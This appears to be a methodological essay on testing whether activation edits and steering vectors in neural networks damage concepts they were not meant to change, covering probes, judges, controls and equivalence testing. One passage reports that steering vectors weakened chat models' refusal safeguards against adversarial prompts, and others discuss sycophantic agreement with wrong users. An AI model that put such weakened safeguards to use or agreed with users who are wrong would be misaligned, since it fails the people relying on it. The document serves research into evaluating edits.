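It isn't obvious whether to believe the internal measure or the judge. The internal measure uses the same vector as the edit, which is a reason for suspicion after the earlier examples. But the edit was off when the model reread the text, so the change must come from the words on the page. The vector might still be responding to a quirk of wording unrelated to the concept, in which case the judge would be right to ignore it. A simple count suggests otherwise, because in the smaller model, at the same steering strength, the name of the broader concept went from 0.51 to 0.73 occurrences per 100 words. The judge missed that increase too.

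Judges also disagree with each other. When Xu and Sun had a second model score a large subset of the answers, its scores correlated with the first judge's at only 0.22 to 0.34 for the Kantian scores and 0.43 to 0.68 for the utilitarian ones. Both judges' scores led to the same conclusion about the vectors. But with this much disagreement, a finding of "no change" from a single judge is weak evidence unless the researcher knows how large a change that judge could have detected.

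No set of questions covers every concept. A general measure, such as the average change in next-word predictions that Sadeghi and Becker used, works without a list of concepts but doesn't show which concept an edit has damaged.

### Damage or consequence?

Even an obvious change in the output may not be damage. If an edit moves Paris to Japan, RAVEL still requires the answer "Europe" for its continent, because only the country was supposed to change. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) argue instead, in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, that when an edit changes a fact, the model's answers about whatever follows from that fact should change too. They call these further changes ripple effects. In one of their examples, an edit moves Rome from Italy to France, so the model should also place the Colosseum in France and give a different language for Rome.

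For the edit to Paris, the two views require different answers:

| Question about Paris | Before the edit | If only the country should change | If the consequences should follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | France | Japan | Japan |
| Continent | Europe | Europe | Asia |
| Language | French | French | Japanese |
| Latitude | 49 | 49 | Depends on what happened to Paris |

A model that gave all the answers in the last column would have an isolation score close to zero. A model that gave the answers in the second-to-last column would pass, even though it would be placing Paris in both Japan and Europe.

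Each view suits a different purpose. Huang and colleagues want to find out whether a network stores the country separately from the language, so they need an edit that changes one without the other. Someone updating a model's knowledge wants related facts to change too, since a model that places Rome in France but still puts the Colosseum in Italy is not much use.

The consequences of an edit aren't always clear, either. An edit that places Paris in Japan should change the city's latitude if Paris has moved, but not if Japan has annexed it. After annexation, Paris would also still be in Europe, and most Parisians would presumably go on speaking French. So a researcher has to say what the edit means before counting its consequences.

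Cohen and colleagues handle this by specifying, for each type of fact, what should change and what should not. If an edit gives the singer Prince a new brother, the brother should have Prince as a sibling, and the model should also list the brother when Prince is referred to by his full name. Prince's mother and existing siblings should stay the same. The benchmark has about 5,000 edits of this kind. The methods Cohen and colleagues tested, which rewrite a model's weights rather than its activations, usually changed the fact itself but often failed to change what followed from it. A test that only checked for unwanted changes would have counted many of those failures as successes.

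In the bird classifier, too, a shift in beak length counts as damage only if the user wants beak length left unchanged. If a leaf covered the beak, the same shift might be a sensible inference from the wings. The edit, the activation and the outputs could be identical in both cases, so no measurement of the network can show whether the shift is damage.

An experiment can sometimes at least show that a side effect was avoidable. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) found that vectors for behaviours with no obvious link to refusal, such as talking as if self-aware, also weakened the safeguards of three chat models. They then searched for a single direction to remove from each vector. Removing it restored resistance to adversarial prompts to roughly the original level or better, and kept most of the intended effect.

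But whether a network can separate two attributes is a poor guide to whether editing one should change the other. In Llama-2-7B, MDAS could largely change a city's country without changing its continent, although a country nearly always determines the continent. Neither MDAS nor the other four methods that Huang and colleagues trained with labels could cleanly separate country from language, although many countries have several languages and many languages are spoken in several countries.

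## How should an edit be tested so that the test can fail?

If researchers evaluate an edit with the same probe they used to make it, they get the same result however much damage the edit does. A harmful edit should fail a useful test, and researchers can confirm that it does by running the test on a harmful edit first. A suitable procedure for one edit, one target concept and several non-target concepts has six steps.

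1. For each non-target concept, write down the outputs that depend on it and the largest change in them that wouldn't matter.
2. Split the labelled data three ways: one part to build and tune the edit, one to train the checking probes, and one for the final test.
3. Run the test on an edit known to disturb a non-target concept (the *positive control*) and on one known to leave it alone (the *negative control*). If the test misses the first or reacts to the second, fix the test.
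4. Freeze the edit. Apply it to the final data at several strengths, alongside random and unrelated edits of the same size.
5. At every strength, record the readings from two families of checking probe and the changes in the outputs.
6. Compare the changes with the limits from step 1, and report them all.

### Setting limits in advance

Goyal and Daumé's tests on over-refusal suggest that the list should include unrelated abilities, closely related behaviours, and those behaviours on unusual inputs. None of the twelve earlier methods and benchmarks they reviewed tested related behaviours on unusual inputs. For the bird classifier, such a test might cover beak length in photographs where a branch hides part of the bird.

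An edit that passes may still do damage outside the list. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, edited four language models to change seven behaviours, such as agreeing with users who are wrong. Raj allowed only edits that cost at most a few percentage points on three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. With a limit of 3 points, accuracy on a mathematics test that wasn't on the list still fell by 10 points on average. (That test had only 64 questions, and in 42 of 56 cases the drop was within the margin of error.)

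Raj's results also show why the final test needs its own data. Raj picked the strongest edit that stayed within the limit on one set of questions, then tested it unchanged on another. With a limit of 1 point, 24 edits qualified. On the second set, 23 of them still changed the target behaviour, but only 9 stayed within the limit. With a limit of 3 points, 40 of 55 edits met both conditions, and with 5 points, 43 of 56 did. Some of the failures at 1 point may reflect small samples, because Raj required the pessimistic end of the confidence interval to stay within the limit. But choosing among many strengths also favours strengths whose losses happened to look small on the first set.

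Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, recommend basing the limit on the smallest change that would matter in practice. In their example, a muscle's pH would have to fall by about 0.3 to explain a loss of force, so they treat changes under 0.1 as negligible. The bird user could ask how far the odds between two similar species can shift before the classifier starts to confuse them.

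A researcher who sets the limit after seeing the results can usually find one that the edit passes. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared ten pairs of language models that differed in how they route tokens between sub-networks. Five pairs counted as equivalent when the limit on the difference in prediction loss was 0.02, and all ten did when it was 0.03. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) derives its limits from its own results, so it uses them only to rule out large effects, not to declare equivalence. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) sets the limit at twice a variation it had measured between layers. That is less arbitrary, but a change no larger than the usual variation can still matter.

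### Testing the test

For a positive control, a researcher could replace the whole activation with one from a bird that has the same wings but a different beak. The network then certainly processes a different beak. But this control is easy to pass, because the new activation is natural and any decent beak probe will register the difference.

A harder control changes the outputs that depend on the beak while holding the editing probe's beak reading fixed. The gradient of those outputs shows which way to move. In the two-coordinate example, the edit (2, −1.5) does this. A check that relies on the editing probe fails this control, so it is unsuitable for judging the real edit.

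Gradually weakening the positive control shows the least damage that the test can detect. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, recommend a similar calibration for tests of whether a steering effect depends on one particular direction. They also showed that a strong edit, which makes a model continue English text in French, could pass their test; if no edit could pass, a failure would mean little.

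The positive control can also show that a limit is too generous. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* includes one routing method that was clearly better than the rest, with a loss 0.025 to 0.041 lower than the best alternative. This method correctly fails to count as equivalent under the main limit of 0.03, but it would have counted as equivalent under the most generous limit, 0.05.

The simplest negative control is to run the editing code at zero strength, which catches some programming errors and shows how much sampled text or a judge's scores vary without an edit. A more demanding control for the probes is to apply the kind of shift that Grant and colleagues call harmless. For example, if the next step multiplies the activation by a matrix M and nothing bypasses that step, a shift v with Mv = 0 can't change the output, so a probe whose reading changes under v gives a false alarm.

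A random edit may have real effects, so it isn't a negative control. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction lowered the share of "social" events in text from the language model OLMo by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at twice that strength. At the lower strength, a probe-guided edit raised the share by 23.7 points compared with the random edit, but by only 17.1 compared with no edit. Researchers should therefore report both comparisons.

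### Comparing edits of equal size

Random and unrelated edits show how much of an effect comes from the edit's size alone. If random edits of the same size disturb the beak outputs as much as the wing edit does, the wing direction isn't the problem, and a smaller edit may help.

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) ran such a comparison for the target concept in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* They gave two language models ten examples of a task, such as translating English words into Spanish, but shuffled the answers among the examples. They then added a vector at one layer to make the models do the task anyway. They computed the vector from the average outputs of selected attention heads on correctly matched examples, not from a probe.

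The score measures how much an edit increases the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one. A score of 1 equals the gain from replacing the last token's activation, at that layer and every later one, with the activation from a correctly matched prompt. Shih and colleagues scaled four other directions to the same length as the task's vector:

| Direction | Llama-3.1-8B, English to Spanish | Qwen2.5-7B, present to past tense |
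|---|---|---|
| Vector for the task | 0.824 | 0.544 |
| Change that correct examples cause on the same prompt | −0.101 | 0.612 |
| Average of that change over other prompts | 0.085 | 0.613 |
| Vector for a different task | −0.028 | 0.665 |
| Random | −0.316 | 0.175 |

In Llama, only the vector for the task worked. In Qwen, three comparison vectors did about as well or better. Two of them come from the same task, so their success isn't surprising, but the third comes from a different task, and its success is hard to reconcile with an effect specific to the past tense. With 64 prompts per model, the confidence intervals for these four Qwen scores overlap widely, so the right vector wasn't clearly better or worse than the others.

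The study covers only one task per model, and Shih and colleagues chose each task because steering worked well on it. It also scores only the target answer, so it doesn't measure damage to non-target concepts.

The vectors were also 26 times as long as the typical change that correct examples cause in Llama, and 77 times as long in Qwen. When Shih and colleagues shortened them to that typical length, the scores fell to 0.017 and 0.007. Results reported at only one strength would not have shown this drop.

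Relying on probes alone would have been even more misleading in another experiment, where Shih and colleagues replaced the last token's activation at just one layer with the activation from the correctly matched prompt. Any probe at that point, linear or not, must then give the same reading as on the correct prompt, so a probe check would have recorded a perfect edit. But the effect on the answer was 0.014 in Qwen and −0.015 in Llama.

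Linear probes could also have hidden the difference between the two models. If the vector for the different task had been orthogonal to a probe's weights, it would not have changed the probe's output in either model, even though in Qwen it changed the answers as much as the correct vector did.

*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) sets each edit's length as a fraction of the activation's length, so that results are comparable between models. But two edits of the same length can disturb a model by very different amounts, so Luo and colleagues, like Sadeghi and Becker, instead matched edits by how much they changed next-word predictions on unrelated text.

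Even then, beating random directions proved to be a weak test. Luo and colleagues studied a vector meant to stop Qwen3-14B from agreeing with users who are wrong. Random directions produced 26.5 per cent of its effect on average, and directions with a cosine of about 0.3 to it produced 73 per cent. A stricter-looking control rebuilds the vector after randomly swapping the labels within pairs of examples. A quarter of these rebuilt vectors had a cosine above 0.5 with the original, so they still contained much of what the swapping was meant to remove. Raj used similar controls on other models, where the comparison edits had almost no effect on average. Researchers therefore need to measure the controls' effects for each new edit.

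### When probes and outputs disagree

The checking probes and the outputs can give the same result or different results for each non-target concept. In this table, "no change" means the researcher has shown that the change is within the limit, and "change" means it exceeds the limit.

| Checking probes | Outputs | What the result supports | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | No change | The edit left the concept alone on these inputs at this strength | Unusual inputs, such as partly hidden birds |
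| Change | No change | A false alarm, or damage that these inputs don't bring out | Inputs that depend on the concept in other ways |
| No change | Change | A false all-clear, or an edit that pushes the answer directly | Different outputs that depend on the same concept |
| Change | Change | Damage to the concept, unless the two changes have separate causes | A second edit that restores the probe reading, to see whether the outputs recover |

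The following invented numbers illustrate the second row. A beak probe scores long-beaked birds 3 points higher than short-beaked ones on average, and the researcher has set a limit of 0.3 points on changes to the beak score. The wing edit raises that score by 0.9. Since the edit adds the same vector to every activation, the score rises by exactly 0.9 on every photograph, so testing more photographs wouldn't make that figure more certain.

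The effect on the outputs varies between photographs. The researcher measures the change in the log-odds between two species with the same wings but different beaks. The limit is a change of 0.2 in either direction, which multiplies or divides the odds by about 1.22.

| Invented results | 25 photographs | 400 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in log-odds | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Standard deviation | 0.60 | 0.60 |
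| Standard error of the average | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| p-value for a difference from zero | 0.41 | 0.001 |
| 90% confidence interval | −0.31 to 0.11 | −0.15 to −0.05 |
| Conclusion | Inconclusive | Within the limit |

With 25 photographs, the interval extends to −0.31, so the edit may well do more damage than the limit allows. Many researchers would still report no effect, because the change isn't statistically significant. With 400 photographs, the change is significant, but the whole interval lies within the limit. Tomek and colleagues stress that the lack of a significant difference is not evidence of equality.

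The method is called *equivalence testing*, and the limit is the *equivalence margin*. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, gives a standard introduction for psychologists and recommends fixing the margin beforehand. The method uses two tests, one of the hypothesis that the true change is −0.2 or lower and one of the hypothesis that it is 0.2 or higher. If both hypotheses are rejected at the 5 per cent level, the 90 per cent confidence interval lies inside the margin. *Multiple testing* (2026) explains that the two tests need no statistical correction here, because the two hypotheses can't both be true.

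A claim that an edit spares every non-target concept also needs no correction for multiple comparisons, provided that every concept has to pass. But each added concept makes it harder for all of them to pass. If each of five concepts has an independent 90 per cent chance of passing, all five pass only 59 per cent of the time. Searching more concepts for damage makes a false alarm more likely. With 20 unharmed concepts and independent tests at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 per cent.

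Researchers can estimate in advance how much data they need. With the standard deviation in the example, about 80 photographs give an 80 per cent chance of showing equivalence if the true average change is zero. If the true change is −0.10, they need about 225 for the same chance.

The average change can be within the margin even when many individual changes are large. If the 400 changes follow a bell curve, about three in four photographs shifted by more than 0.2 in either direction. Other differences between the two species may explain part of this. But a user who corrects one photograph at a time needs a second limit, such as a maximum share of photographs with large shifts.

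### Do output tests make probes redundant?

Testing the model's outputs is nearly enough for a user who only wants the right outputs on familiar inputs. But, as Grant and colleagues point out, nobody can test every context in which an edit might cause trouble. A change in a checking probe's output gives the researcher a reason to look further and suggests which concept to examine. A probe that failed the positive control can't do this reliably.

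Researchers who want to explain how a network works also need to examine its activations, because different edits can produce similar outputs. Shih and colleagues trained a Qwen model to track a hidden yes-or-no state through a series of moves. When they rewrote the state inside the activation, the model applied the next move to the new state 80 per cent of the time. A steering vector produced the intended next state in 64 per cent of cases. Only 6 to 13 per cent of the vector's squared length lay in the directions used to rewrite the state, so the similar outputs do not show that the two edits worked in the same way.

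### Can anyone afford this for edits at run time?

Someone correcting a bird photograph can't wait for hundreds of comparison edits, but the developer can do most of the testing beforehand, on the kinds of correction that users are likely to make. Each of the 112 attributes can be changed from no to yes or from yes to no, which gives 224 single corrections. Testing one correction with 225 photographs, six strengths, 20 comparison edits and two controls takes 31,050 runs of the later layers, which a modern graphics processor can finish in minutes for a typical image classifier. There are 24,864 possible corrections to two attributes at once, so the developer would have to test a sample of those.

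Testing edits on language models takes more resources. Each of Shih and colleagues' experiments took about an hour on one data-centre processor, and tests on free text also need a judge.

At run time, the system can check whether an edit resembles those that passed testing, both in the concept it changes and in how far it moves the activation. For the bird classifier, it can also compare the odds between species with the same wings before and after the edit. This takes almost no extra computation, because the network has already computed both sets of outputs. A similar check on a language model would require asking it extra questions, so the developer might check only a sample of edits.

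These measures don't guarantee that any particular correction is safe, especially on an unusual input. When a mistake could be serious, as with a chest X-ray, the developer could allow only corrections that have already passed testing and show the user the original diagnosis next to the edited one.
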